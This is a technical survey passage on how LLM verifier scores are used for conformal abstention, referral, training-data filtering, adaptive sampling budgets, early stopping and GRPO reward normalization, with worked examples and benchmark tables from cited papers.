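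Gu and colleagues weight a chain with score q by exp(q). As with the exponential weights of Taubenfeld and colleagues, adding a constant to every score on one problem leaves the vote shares unchanged, so they can be compared across problems even when a reward model's raw scores can't.

A "confident error" occurs when the system answers and is wrong. The confident-error rate is the number of these errors divided by the total number of problems, including those on which the system abstains. A system that answers half of its problems and has a confident-error rate of 10% therefore gets one in five of its answers wrong.

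To set a cutoff with a target rate α, the developer:

1. Labels n problems, runs the complete system on each, and records the winner's vote share and whether the winner is correct.
2. Counts, for each possible cutoff, the wrong winners whose share exceeds it.
3. Chooses the lowest cutoff at which this count is at most (n + 1)α − 1.
4. Answers a new problem only if the winner's share exceeds that cutoff.

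With 200 labelled problems and a target of 10%, the limit in the third step is 19.1, so at most 19 wrong answers may pass. This is one fewer than 10% of 200, to allow for an error on the new problem. If the system gets that problem wrong too, there are 20 errors in 201 problems, which is still under 10%.

The guarantee follows from that count. Suppose the 201 problems are exchangeable, meaning that any of them was equally likely to be the new one. If we knew all 201 labels, we could pick the lowest cutoff that keeps the error rate over all of them at or below 10%, and the new problem's chance of being one of those errors would be at most 10%. The cutoff from the 200 labelled problems is never lower than this one, so it can't produce more errors. The guarantee holds even if the vote share is not a probability, or is uninformative.

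The bound holds only on average over possible calibration sets and new problems, so a particular cutoff can do worse. In one set of experiments with a 10% target, Gu and colleagues repeated the procedure on 20 random splits of the data. The error rate on the test problems had a standard deviation of 4.0 points with 50 labelled problems, 2.3 points with 200 and 1.1 points with 500.

### When abstaining helps

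A system that always abstains satisfies the guarantee too. For abstention to improve accuracy, the cutoff must let through a larger share of correct winners than of wrong ones. Gu and colleagues call this condition separability. If T is the share of correct winners that pass, F is the share of wrong winners that pass, and a is the accuracy when the system always answers, then

accuracy of the answers given − a = a(1 − a)(T − F) / (aT + (1 − a)F).

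The denominator is the share of problems answered. If T = F at every cutoff, as for a verifier that gives every answer the same score, abstaining can't improve accuracy.

The tests of the method covered four benchmarks and four open models in ten combinations, with 200 labelled problems each. HotpotQA questions require facts from several passages, and MATH-Hard contains only the level 5 problems from MATH. The table shows percentages for weights from an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

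| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy, always answering | Answered, 10% target | Accuracy of those | Confident errors | Answered, 5% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-1.7B | 74.0 | 74.7 | 87.2 | 9.6 | 62.9 |
| GSM8K | R1-Qwen-1.5B | 87.3 | 94.4 | 90.4 | 9.1 | 79.7 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-4-E4B | 90.7 | 98.7 | 91.4 | 8.5 | 85.2 |
| MATH | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.8 | 74.9 | 87.4 | 9.5 | 62.9 |
| MATH | R1-Qwen-1.5B | 62.3 | 50.1 | 80.9 | 9.7 | 27.1 |
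| MATH | Gemma-4-E4B | 58.7 | 31.5 | 69.1 | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| MATH-Hard | Qwen3-8B | 53.6 | 54.8 | 83.7 | 9.0 | 44.8 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.9 | 27.0 | 66.8 | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| HotpotQA | Gemma-4-E4B | 72.8 | 56.2 | 83.4 | 9.4 | 17.9 |
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 70.4 | 53.3 | 81.6 | 9.9 | 13.1 |

The confident-error rates are all close to the target, as the theory predicts, but the share of problems left unanswered to meet the guarantee varies widely. For Qwen3-1.7B on GSM8K, the figures imply that 88% of correct winners and 37% of wrong ones passed. For Gemma-4-E4B on MATH, only 37% of correct winners and 24% of wrong ones passed, so the system answered less than a third of the problems and was still wrong on nearly a third of those.

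Gu and colleagues report that R1-Qwen-1.5B reaches 90.1% accuracy on GSM8K with less than 5% of problems unanswered, compared with 82% for a plain majority vote. Part of this gain comes from weighting the votes, which raised accuracy to 87.3% without any abstention.

Plain majority votes also give a coarser cutoff, since with 16 samples the vote share can take at most 16 values. With a 5% target, majority voting answered no problems in three of the ten combinations because too many unanimous answers were wrong.

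A system that is often wrong must abstain often, even if its scores rank answers perfectly. If it errs on 51% of problems and the target error rate is 10%, it must leave at least 41% unanswered. With that error rate and target on HotpotQA, Qwen3-1.7B left 73% unanswered. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) says more generally that no correction applied after generation can avoid heavy abstention when the error rate is well above the target.

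### One cutoff for easy and hard problems

Suppose a system receives 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard problems, and one cutoff accepts 1,000 of its answers. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The payoff uses λ = 4.

| | Accepted | Correct | Precision | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 800 | 784 | 98% | 720 |
| Hard problems | 200 | 116 | 58% | −220 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 500 |

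The system would earn 220 more by declining every hard problem, even though its overall precision of 90% is above the break-even point of 80%. A conformal guarantee doesn't reveal this. The confident-error rate is 5% (100 in 2,000), even though 42% of the accepted answers to hard problems are wrong.

If the score were calibrated within each group, a single cutoff of 0.8 would work for both, because every accepted answer would have at least an 80% chance of being correct. Without such a score, the developer can set a separate cutoff for hard problems. If a higher cutoff accepts 60 of the 1,000 hard answers and 54 of those are correct, hard problems now contribute 54 − 6 × 4 = 30 to the payoff.

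Checking the new cutoff for hard problems takes more labelled data than checking the shared cutoff. Measuring a precision of 90% with a standard error of five points takes 36 accepted answers. The shared cutoff accepts half of all answers, so this requires 72 labelled problems on average. The new cutoff accepts only 6% of hard answers, so it requires 600 labelled hard problems. The system must also recognise which problems are hard, because users' questions don't come with a difficulty level.

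A guarantee about precision is even harder to obtain. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, consider a test that certifies, with 90% confidence, that at most 10% of accepted answers are wrong, when the developer tries ten cutoffs. Even with no errors, the test requires 44 accepted examples. At an acceptance rate of 6%, the developer would need over 700 labelled hard problems to get that many. A system whose true precision is 90% would get 44 in a row right only about 1% of the time.

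### Declining to answer

Chen and Li tested conformal cutoffs on a system that produces one answer per problem. They trained the generator, Qwen3-8B, to finish within about 4,000 tokens, then ran it with limits of about 4,000 and 8,000. Each answer's score is the average surprise, −log(probability), of the 10% least expected tokens in the text after the model stops thinking, based on the generator's own token probabilities. The system withholds the answer if the score is too high.

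They used 500 labelled problems from DAPO, a set of mathematics problems, and 300 from the harder Omni-MATH, with a target of 6.5% wrong answers. All figures are per 100 problems, and the payoffs for λ = 4 are calculated from the other figures. The generator sometimes ran out of tokens, so correct and wrong answers don't add up to 100 even without a cutoff.

| | Correct / wrong, no cutoff | Correct / wrong, with cutoff | Precision with cutoff | Payoff with cutoff |
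|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO, 4K tokens | 41.4 / 18.9 | 33.9 / 7.1 | 83% | 5.5 |
| DAPO, 8K tokens | 57.5 / 26.4 | 39.1 / 5.9 | 87% | 15.5 |
| Omni-MATH, 4K tokens | 29.3 / 30.3 | 16.7 / 5.8 | 74% | −6.5 |
| Omni-MATH, 8K tokens | 38.8 / 41.8 | 18.0 / 6.5 | 73% | −8.0 |

The cutoff removed most of the wrong answers in every case, though on DAPO with 4K tokens the error rate ended up slightly above the target. It also removed over 40% of the correct answers on Omni-MATH. With λ = 4, the system would lose points there despite meeting its error target, because a limit on errors per problem doesn't account for the penalty for each error. A developer who knows the penalty should use it to choose the target, or tune the cutoff for payoff directly.

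Chen and Li also tested a cutoff on problems that don't resemble the labelled ones used to set it. For a smaller generator, Qwen3.5-4B, the cutoff set on DAPO accepted every valid answer on Omni-MATH. The wrong-answer rate was 9.8% with 4K tokens and 12.8% with 8K, about one and a half to two times the target. Setting a new cutoff with 300 labelled Omni-MATH problems lowered the rates to 3.7% and 5.8%.

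The choice of score also made a large difference. Scoring only the tokens of the final boxed answer gave an AUC of 0.63 for Qwen3-8B on Omni-MATH with 4K tokens, compared with 0.76 for the score above. In one case the model wrote a wrong integer with almost complete certainty, and only the text before it showed any uncertainty.

### Passing the case to a person or a stronger model

When someone else can take over, abstaining is no longer worth zero. Suppose a stronger model would answer correctly with probability q, at an extra cost c. Keeping the first answer is then better than referring the problem when

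p ≥ q − c/(1 + λ).

With λ = 4, q = 0.9 and c = 0.25, the cutoff is 0.85. On a harder problem where the stronger model has only a 30% chance, it drops to 0.25. A person who is right 98% of the time at a cost of 1 gives a cutoff of 0.78, which stays about the same on every problem that person can handle. Referral to a person is therefore close to ordinary abstention, whereas referral to a model also requires an estimate of how the second model will do. (If both probabilities are low enough, declining is better than either.)

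Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, quantifies the effect of that second probability. Take a score s from the first model, and refer the lowest-scoring problems. For a model that is right a fraction π of the time, define

Γ = π(1 − π)(AUC − ½),

where the AUC measures how well s predicts whether *that* model is right. Averaged over all referral rates, the accuracy gained over referring problems at random is Γ for the first model minus Γ for the second.

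Suppose the first model is right 60% of the time, and its score predicts whether it is right with an AUC of 0.8. Its Γ is then 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072. If the score is unrelated to whether the second model succeeds, the average gain is 7.2 points. But if the second model is right 80% of the time and the same score predicts its success with an AUC of 0.7, we subtract 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032, and the gain falls to 4.0 points. When a score mostly measures difficulty, many of the problems referred to the stronger model are ones it will also get wrong.

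Bouchard tested eight models on five benchmarks with nine different scores. The best pair of models at each budget raised accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 points over the best single model. Allowing a third, fourth or fifth model did not help in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points. In simulations with an AUC of 0.9, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks when the scores reflected only whether the current model was right. The gains disappeared when the scores also reflected difficulty shared by all the models, even though the AUC was the same.

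One remedy is to train the score to predict how much referral would help, meaning the difference between the two models' correctness. For scores based on a text embedding of the question and answer, this increased the gain from two-model systems on four of the five benchmarks, for example from 4.7 to 7.3 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and made almost no difference on the fifth. Such a score isn't a probability that the answer is correct, so it shouldn't be calibrated as one.

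Referral with a tuned cutoff can work with uncalibrated scores, but only if the scores vary. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) describes a system in which a small model grades educational tests and refers uncertain decisions to a large model. The tuning procedure tries 99 cutoffs on 2,100 decisions and picks the cheapest whose agreement score is within 0.02 of the large model's. For one small model, Gemini Lite, no cutoff qualified because its stated confidences were too similar to separate good decisions from bad ones.

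### Filtering solutions for training data

Developers often generate many solutions and train a model on those a verifier accepts. As in best-of-n, rejecting a correct solution does little harm, but accepting a wrong one adds it to the training set.

In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured both drawbacks on introductory programming problems. They trained Qwen3-4B on sets of 1,300 of its own solutions, varying how many passed all the hidden tests. The table shows the improvement on 470 new problems, averaged over 23 training runs.

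| Correct solutions in the set | Improvement (points) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7.39 |
| 87.5% | 6.32 |
| 75% | 5.37 |
| 50% | 3.59 |
| 25% | 1.89 |

The improvement is almost exactly proportional to the share of correct solutions. By contrast, hiding three quarters of each problem's correct solutions from the selection, while keeping the training set the same size, changed the result by only −0.03 points (interval −0.74 to 0.63). So a filter should use the highest cutoff that still fills the training set. Keeping the highest-scoring solutions does this without any calibration, but a developer who wants to know the precision in advance needs either labels or scores that stay calibrated among the selected solutions.

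The proportional relationship also suggests that wrong solutions did little harm beyond taking the place of correct ones. If so, filtering should help less when it shrinks the training set. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found something like this in experiments on training data for reasoning models, where no filter that kept 31,600 of the 63,200 answers clearly beat training on all of them. But for mathematics, a random half of the answers also beat every filtered half, which precision alone can't explain.

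A likely reason is that filters change the mix of problems. The cutoff in the earlier example accepted 80% of answers to easy problems and 20% of answers to hard ones, so if half the answers were to easy problems before filtering, 80% would be afterwards. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) reports this shift towards easier problems when solutions have to pass more tests. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues avoided this shift in their main comparison by keeping the number of solutions per problem fixed.

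Limiting the number of solutions per problem reduces the imbalance. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) found that training on one accepted solution per problem worked better than training on all of them, and suggests that the larger set gave too much weight to problems with many accepted solutions. Choosing the highest-scoring solution to each problem, as in best-of-n, only requires scores that rank solutions correctly within a problem. Excluding problems on which every solution is wrong still requires a cutoff, which only works if scores are comparable across problems.

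## Deciding how many answers to sample and when to stop

If a system samples 64 answers to every problem, most of them are unnecessary on an easy problem, and 64 may still be too few for a hard one. A developer can use verifier scores to adjust the number in two ways. One is to convert an estimated chance of success into a number of samples before generating anything, which requires accurate probabilities. The other is to generate answers until one scores above a cutoff, which works without accurate probabilities if the cutoff is tuned on labelled data.

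### The sample-size formula

Suppose each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others. All n samples are then wrong with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least one correct answer with probability C, we need (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C. Taking logarithms and dividing by log(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ log(1 − C) / log(1 − p),

rounded up to a whole number. The table uses C = 0.99. Its last column shows what happens if the verifier reports 0.5 for every problem, so that the system always draws 7 samples.

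| True chance per sample | Samples needed | Chance of a correct answer among 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 21 | 79% |
| 0.1 | 44 | 52% |
| 0.01 | 459 | 7% |

For small p, the formula gives roughly 4.6/p samples, so the error in the sample count depends on the ratio of the estimate to the true value. If the verifier's estimate is 0.03 and the true value is 0.01, the system draws 152 samples instead of 459, and its chance of finding a correct answer is 78%. In the ECE, this is a gap of only 0.02.

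Calibration over a whole dataset isn't enough to decide how many answers to sample. Suppose each sampled answer has a 20% chance of being correct on half of the problems and an 80% chance on the other half, and the verifier gives every answer a score of 0.5. These scores are calibrated, but 7 samples find a correct answer on only 79% of the harder problems and about 90% of all problems. The extra samples on the easy problems don't make up for having too few on the hard ones.

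Two methods allow for this uncertainty. Ma and colleagues average the chance of success over the predicted distribution of p and choose the smallest n for which the average reaches C. In the example, this gives 18 samples. Park and colleagues put a low quantile of the distribution into the formula. The 10% quantile in the example is 0.2, which gives 21 samples.

### Finding a correct answer and returning it

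The formula covers only whether the pool contains a correct answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses a system that returns a random answer from those its verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts a share T of correct answers and F of wrong ones, each sample passes with probability s = pT + (1 − p)F, and the system returns a correct answer with probability

(pT/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ).

If 10% of samples are correct (p = 0.1) and the verifier accepts 95% of correct answers (T = 0.95) and 10% of wrong ones (F = 0.1), going from 7 samples to 44 raises the chance that the pool contains a correct answer from 52% to 99%, but the chance of returning one rises only from 39% to 51%. More samples can't raise it further, because only 51% of accepted answers are correct.

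### Adaptive budgets for best-of-n

Park and colleagues use the formula in a method they call instance-adaptive scaling. For best-of-n, the PRM estimates the generator's chance of success from the problem alone. They put the 10% quantile from their quantile regression into the formula with C = 0.99 and draw at most 64 samples.

The original PRM then picks the answer. Park and colleagues do this so that the comparison with a fixed number of samples is fair. The fine-tuning adds small updates to the original network, so both scores are available with little overhead.

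The uncorrected PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was useless for setting budgets. On MATH500, its estimates led to an average of 1.04 samples per problem. The formula gives a budget of one sample only when the estimate is at least 0.99, so the PRM must have scored nearly every problem that high from the problem alone. With Llama-3.2-1B as the generator, accuracy fell from 47.6% for best-of-64 to 22.8%, about the same as for one answer.

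The table gives accuracy in percent with the corrected scores. "Budget" is the average number of samples as a share of 64.

| Generator | MATH500, best-of-64 | Adaptive | Budget | AIME, best-of-64 | Adaptive | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 47.6 | 46.2 | 64% | 0.0 | 1.7 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4 | 62.2 | 36% | 5.0 | 3.3 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 76.6 | 75.4 | 25% | 15.0 | 15.2 | 94% |
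| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.4 | 83.7 | 23% | 11.7 | 18.9 | 91% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 34% | 18.3 | 12.2 | 97% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 86.4 | 85.7 | 31% | 26.7 | 18.0 | 96% |

On MATH500, the adaptive budgets cut the number of samples by between a third and three quarters and lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 2.2 points. On AIME they cut almost no samples, because nearly all the problems were hard and the corrected PRM scored them that way. Accuracy on AIME rose by 7 points for one generator and fell by nearly 9 for another. The AIME set has only 60 problems, so each is worth 1.7 points, and cutting the number of samples by 4% is unlikely to have caused changes this large.

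The correction looks more effective when it is compared against a PRM whose uncorrected scores allow only one sample per problem. Math-Shepherd's uncorrected scores allowed about 5.5 samples per problem on MATH500. Correcting them raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 32.1% to 36.3%, using about 41 samples. For four of the other five generators, the correction also increased the budget, to between 7 and 16 samples, but accuracy changed by about one point at most and fell for two of them.

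When a verifier selects badly, sampling fewer answers can limit the loss of accuracy. On MATH500, using ReasonEval-7B to choose among R1-Qwen-7B's answers was less accurate than taking a single answer, but accuracy fell less with an adaptive budget of about 11 samples (to 70.2%) than with 64 samples (to 62.8%).

### Adaptive beam search

Beam search needs a new estimate as each solution progresses. Park and colleagues' standard version keeps the 8 best partial solutions and writes 8 continuations of each. One adaptive version varies the number of continuations. If the least promising of the 8 partial solutions has an estimated chance of success of 0.1, the formula gives 44 attempts, or 6 continuations each. At 0.5 it gives 7 attempts, so one continuation each is enough. Another version fixes the continuations at 8 and varies how many partial solutions it keeps.

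Varying the continuations on MATH500 kept accuracy within about one percentage point of standard beam search, or improved it, with 37% to 99% of the compute. R1-Llama-8B's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.4% with 40% of the compute. On AIME, R1-Qwen-7B's accuracy rose from 13.3% to 31.7%, while Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 21.7% to 18.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the search compared solutions only every five steps to save time. The large gains also depend on weak baselines, since standard beam search with R1-Qwen-7B on AIME did slightly worse than a single attempt.

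### Sharing a fixed budget among problems

The formula gives the most samples to the problems with the lowest chance of success. This can be a poor way to spend a limited budget. After k samples, one more raises the chance of having a correct answer by

p(1 − p)ᵏ,

the probability that the first k are wrong and the next is right. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) derives this gain and gives each new sample to the problem where it is currently largest. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) notes that this greedy procedure is exactly optimal for the expected number of problems with a correct sample, provided that the probabilities are right.

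| Chance per sample | Gain from the 1st sample (points) | From the 8th | From the 45th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

An eighth sample helps most on a problem where each sample has about a 0.1 chance of being correct. If only a few samples are available, it is never a good use of them to try a problem where that chance is 0.001.

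*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) tested the formula against this optimum on stored samples, with an average of 16 per problem. The formula used the true success rates, so estimation error did not affect the results. The last column gives the formula's improvement compared with using 16 samples for every problem, as a share of the largest possible improvement.

| Generator and problems | Mean chance per sample | Largest possible gain (points) | Share the formula achieved |
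|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, MATH | 1.3% | 8.4 | 0% |
| Llama-3-70B, CodeContests | 7.4% | 6.0 | 2% |
| Gemma-2B, MATH | 9.3% | 7.4 | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 26.8% | 6.3 | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B, MATH | 47.9% | 7.6 | 74% |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 76.8% | 1.9 | 93% |

These are older models, but the pattern follows from the gain formula and should hold for any model on problems that are hard for it. A good allocation therefore requires both accurate probabilities and a rule for using them that suits the budget.

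If a program can confirm correct answers, as unit tests do for code, the system can stop work on each problem once it is solved and only has to decide which unsolved problem to try next. Bae found that no method beat taking turns unless it had information about the individual problems. Using a related model's past success rates on the same problems raised the share of MATH problems that Pythia-1.4B solved from 14% to 27%. These rates only had to rank the problems, because Bae used labelled results to convert them into probabilities. The gain shrank steadily as Bae added noise to the ranking. With Thompson sampling, one of the three methods tested, it disappeared when the rank correlation fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

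The gain also depended on the checker almost never accepting wrong answers. On the hard problem sets, the gain persisted when the checker rejected 20% of correct answers, but accepting 2% of wrong answers removed about 40% of the gain, and accepting 5% removed nearly all of it. At 5%, a problem that the generator can't solve has a 56% chance of being removed from the pool within 16 attempts because the checker accepted a wrong answer.

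### Stopping at the first high score

A stopping rule needs no estimate in advance. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes the simplest version, which draws answers one at a time until a score reaches a cutoff. If Tim's answers arrive as 34 (scored 0.55), 42 (0.58) and 34 (0.62), a system with a cutoff of 0.6 stops after three samples and returns 34. With a cutoff of 0.57, it would stop after two and return 42.

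*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) uses this rule with a score that isn't a probability of correctness. Korman trained a model to reconstruct a generator's reasoning from the problem and the answer. The score is the average log-probability per token that this model assigns to the reasoning. The system returns the first answer that scores above a cutoff.

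The generator was Qwen3-0.6B. In the Countdown task, it had to combine four given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The table compares the percentage of correct selections under the rule with the percentage under one that stops once the most common answer leads by a set number of votes.

| Average samples drawn | Countdown, score cutoff | Countdown, vote lead | GSM8K, score cutoff | GSM8K, vote lead |
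|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 76.7 | 60.6 | 74.7 | 69.4 |
| About 4 | 96.2 | 66.7 | 75.2 | 74.6 |
| About 8 | 96.8 | 74.0 | 76.2 | 75.6 |
| All 32 | 96.9 | 75.3 | 76.5 | 75.4 |

On Countdown, four samples did nearly as well as 32. But a few lines of code can check a Countdown answer, so nobody needs a verifier there. On GSM8K, where a verifier would be useful, the advantage over voting was clear only at about two samples. Korman also excluded problems where all 32 samples were right or all were wrong. On a problem with no correct samples, the rule either uses the whole sample budget or stops at a wrong answer, so accuracy and the average number of samples would differ in deployment.

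A more elaborate rule weighs each sample's cost against its expected benefit. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) treats sampling as a Pandora's box problem, in which each box has an opening cost and contains an unknown reward. The system keeps sampling while the expected improvement over the best score so far exceeds the cost of another sample. Adding a constant to all scores on a problem doesn't affect this decision, but doubling them doubles the expected improvement without changing the cost. The scores must therefore be in the same units as the cost.

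### Stopping many solutions at once

Drawing answers one at a time is slow, so Kim and colleagues apply a cutoff while the generator writes 64 solutions in parallel. Reasoning models often write "Wait" before they reconsider, about once every 200 tokens on AIME problems. At each "Wait", the system branches off, prompts the generator for its answer so far and has the verifier score it. As soon as an answer's score reaches the cutoff, the system stops all 64 solutions and returns that answer. If no score reaches the cutoff, it returns the highest-scoring final answer.

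The verifier is a version of the Multi-Sequence Verifier that uses only the answers produced so far. On MATH, it needed less than half the tokens to match the best accuracy of the verifiers that score answers separately. It also had the best trade-off between accuracy and tokens on every other benchmark except Omni-MATH. The advantage was clear only with 16 or more parallel solutions.

The verifier's running time matters because the verifier has to score many answers. Without early stopping, generating 64 solutions to an AIME problem took 132 seconds. Scoring the intermediate answers added 0.01 seconds for the small probe, 23 for the Multi-Sequence Verifier and 119 for the 7-billion-parameter PRM. The PRM's trade-off looked better than the probe's when measured in tokens but was much worse when measured in time.

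Checking so often also creates many chances to stop at a wrong answer. With solutions of up to 4,096 tokens, the verifier may score about 1,300 intermediate answers to one problem. If each wrong answer had a 0.1% chance of passing the cutoff, independently of the others, the system would stop at a wrong answer on 73% of the problems it couldn't solve. Real errors are correlated, which lowers this figure, but the cutoff still has to be strict.

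As with abstention, rescaling all the scores changes no stopping decisions if the developer moves the cutoff to match. Temperature scaling therefore couldn't have improved the probe's trade-off between accuracy and tokens, although Kim and colleagues argue that early stopping depends on a well-calibrated verifier. Better discrimination could have improved that trade-off, and the Multi-Sequence Verifier did discriminate better. On AIME, its AUC over all intermediate answers was 0.966, compared with 0.906 for the version that scores one answer at a time.

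A tuned cutoff requires scores that are comparable across problems and across stages of generation. If a Bradley–Terry reward model's scores are shifted by a different constant on each problem, a single cutoff might stop sampling immediately on one problem and never on another. If answers scored 0.9 are correct 60% of the time after 500 tokens and 95% of the time after 3,000, a single cutoff of 0.9 would accept too many early answers. The developer can correct this by using a higher cutoff for the early stage, without knowing the probabilities.

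The sample-size formula depends on calibrated estimates. Squaring a correct estimate of 0.5 gives 0.25, which raises the number of samples from 7 to 17. A developer could lower C to compensate, but no single value would restore the right number for every problem.

### When the chance of success is very low

If each sample for a problem has a 1% chance of being correct, 64 samples have a 47% chance of including at least one correct answer. At 0.1% per sample, the chance falls to 6%. Park and colleagues give such problems the maximum budget. They describe this as perhaps optimistic and mention saying "I don't know" or passing the problem to a more capable model as alternatives.

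One way to choose between these options is to compare the expected cost of a correct answer. If each sample is correct with probability p, and the system can recognise a correct answer and stop, it needs 1/p samples on average. Suppose a sample costs 1 from a small model and 20 from a stronger one, and a correct answer is worth 60.

| Small model's chance | Cost per correct answer | Stronger model's chance | Cost per correct answer | Best choice |
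|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 | 22 | Sample the small model |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.5 | 40 | Switch models |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.05 | 400 | Stop |

Small errors in the estimate can change the decision. In the middle row, an estimate of 0.03 for the small model would put its cost at 33, and the system would keep sampling from it even though switching is cheaper. As with referral after abstention, the system also needs an estimate for the stronger model.

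Drawing more samples is less worthwhile with an imperfect verifier than the table suggests. The verifier from the earlier example accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, so at p = 0.01 only about 9% of the answers it accepts would be correct. More samples would mostly add wrong answers to the accepted set. If wrong answers carry a penalty, a cutoff that accounts for it would reject every answer the verifier accepts, and the system should stop sampling or switch models.

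The system can also revise its estimate as it samples, because every failure is evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose each sample's chance of being correct is either 20% or 0.1%, and the system initially treats both as equally likely. The first sample then has a 10% chance of being correct. After 20 failures, the chance for the next one is 0.3%, so a problem that was worth trying at first may no longer be worth another sample.

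## Using verifier scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses verifier scores to train the generator. The generator samples several answers to a problem, the verifier scores them, and a training step makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Errors in the scores can accumulate because the generator learns from them and the verifier then scores the updated generator's answers.

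Most open reasoning models are trained with GRPO or a close relative. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break it down into four steps for each prompt:

1. Sample a group of G answers from the generator.
2. Give each answer i a reward rᵢ, such as its verifier score.
3. Compute each answer's advantage, Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. Change the generator's parameters by a small multiple of the average of Aᵢ × ∇log π(yᵢ).

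Here π(yᵢ) is the probability that the generator writes answer yᵢ, and ∇log π(yᵢ) is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest. Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. Reinforcement learning researchers call these methods policy gradients because they call the generator a policy.

### Which changes to the scores cancel

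The table shows the advantages of Tim's four answers from the best-of-4 example, with their verifier scores in brackets.

| Reward | 34 (0.62) | 34 (0.55) | 42 (0.58) | 30 (0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier score | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.55 | −1.71 |
| Verifier score squared | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.53 | −1.69 |
| 1 if correct, 0 if not | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Best-of-4 returns a correct answer here, but training on the same scores raises the probability of the wrong 42, and by more than that of the second 34. GRPO uses every score in the group, so ranking errors below the top response can harm training even though they don't change what best-of-n returns.

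Adding a constant to every score on a prompt raises the mean by the same amount, and multiplying every score by a positive number multiplies the standard deviation by the same number, so both changes cancel. Verifier B, which scored correct answers 0.99 and wrong ones 0.98, would therefore train a generator as well as a perfect verifier would, and the arbitrary constant in a Bradley–Terry reward model does no harm. The effects of squaring don't cancel, as the table shows. Neither do those of temperature scaling and Platt scaling, which act on the log-odds and so change the relative sizes of the gaps between scores.

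Agnihotri and Kapoor argue that calibration lets developers compare rewards across prompts. GRPO never compares score levels across prompts, so this advantage mostly disappears.

### Prompts on which every answer is wrong

Suppose all four answers to a very hard problem are wrong and the verifier scores them 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02. These scores are excellent as probabilities. Their mean is 0.02 and their standard deviation is 0.007, so normalizing them gives advantages of −1.41, 0, 1.41 and 0. This turns a difference of 0.02, which may be noise, into a training signal as strong as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

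The effect is more striking in larger groups. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) gives an example with eight answers, where seven have equal rewards and one has a higher reward, however small the difference. The answer with the higher reward gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, exactly as if it were the only correct answer.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that when rewards are 0 or 1, the size of a prompt's update is proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For a group of eight answers, the standard deviation is 0.5 when half are correct, 0.33 when one is, and zero when all get the same reward, so a prompt whose answers are all correct or all wrong produces no update. Continuous scores almost always produce an update, even for such a prompt, because they are almost never all equal.

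A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, and some developers divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch of prompts instead. The last column assumes a batch standard deviation of 0.3.

| | Division by the group's standard deviation | No division | Division by the batch's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that cancel | A shift and a rescaling for each prompt | A shift for each prompt | A shift for each prompt, one rescaling for the batch |
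| Advantages of the four wrong answers | −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0 | −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0 | −0.03, 0, 0.03, 0 |

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a Bradley–Terry reward model, with and without the division. Omitting the division raised the win rate from 57.0% to 61.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, and from 61.1% to 68.1% for creative writing on another benchmark. Omitting it made little difference on mathematics with exact 0-or-1 rewards.

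Another remedy is to skip prompts on which the rewards barely differ. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that the generator assigns to the reference answer, given its reasoning, as the reward. It drops prompts whose rewards have a standard deviation below a moving threshold. Without this filter, accuracy fell from 55.4% to 52.5% on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and from 56.5% to 55.1% on a mathematics benchmark.

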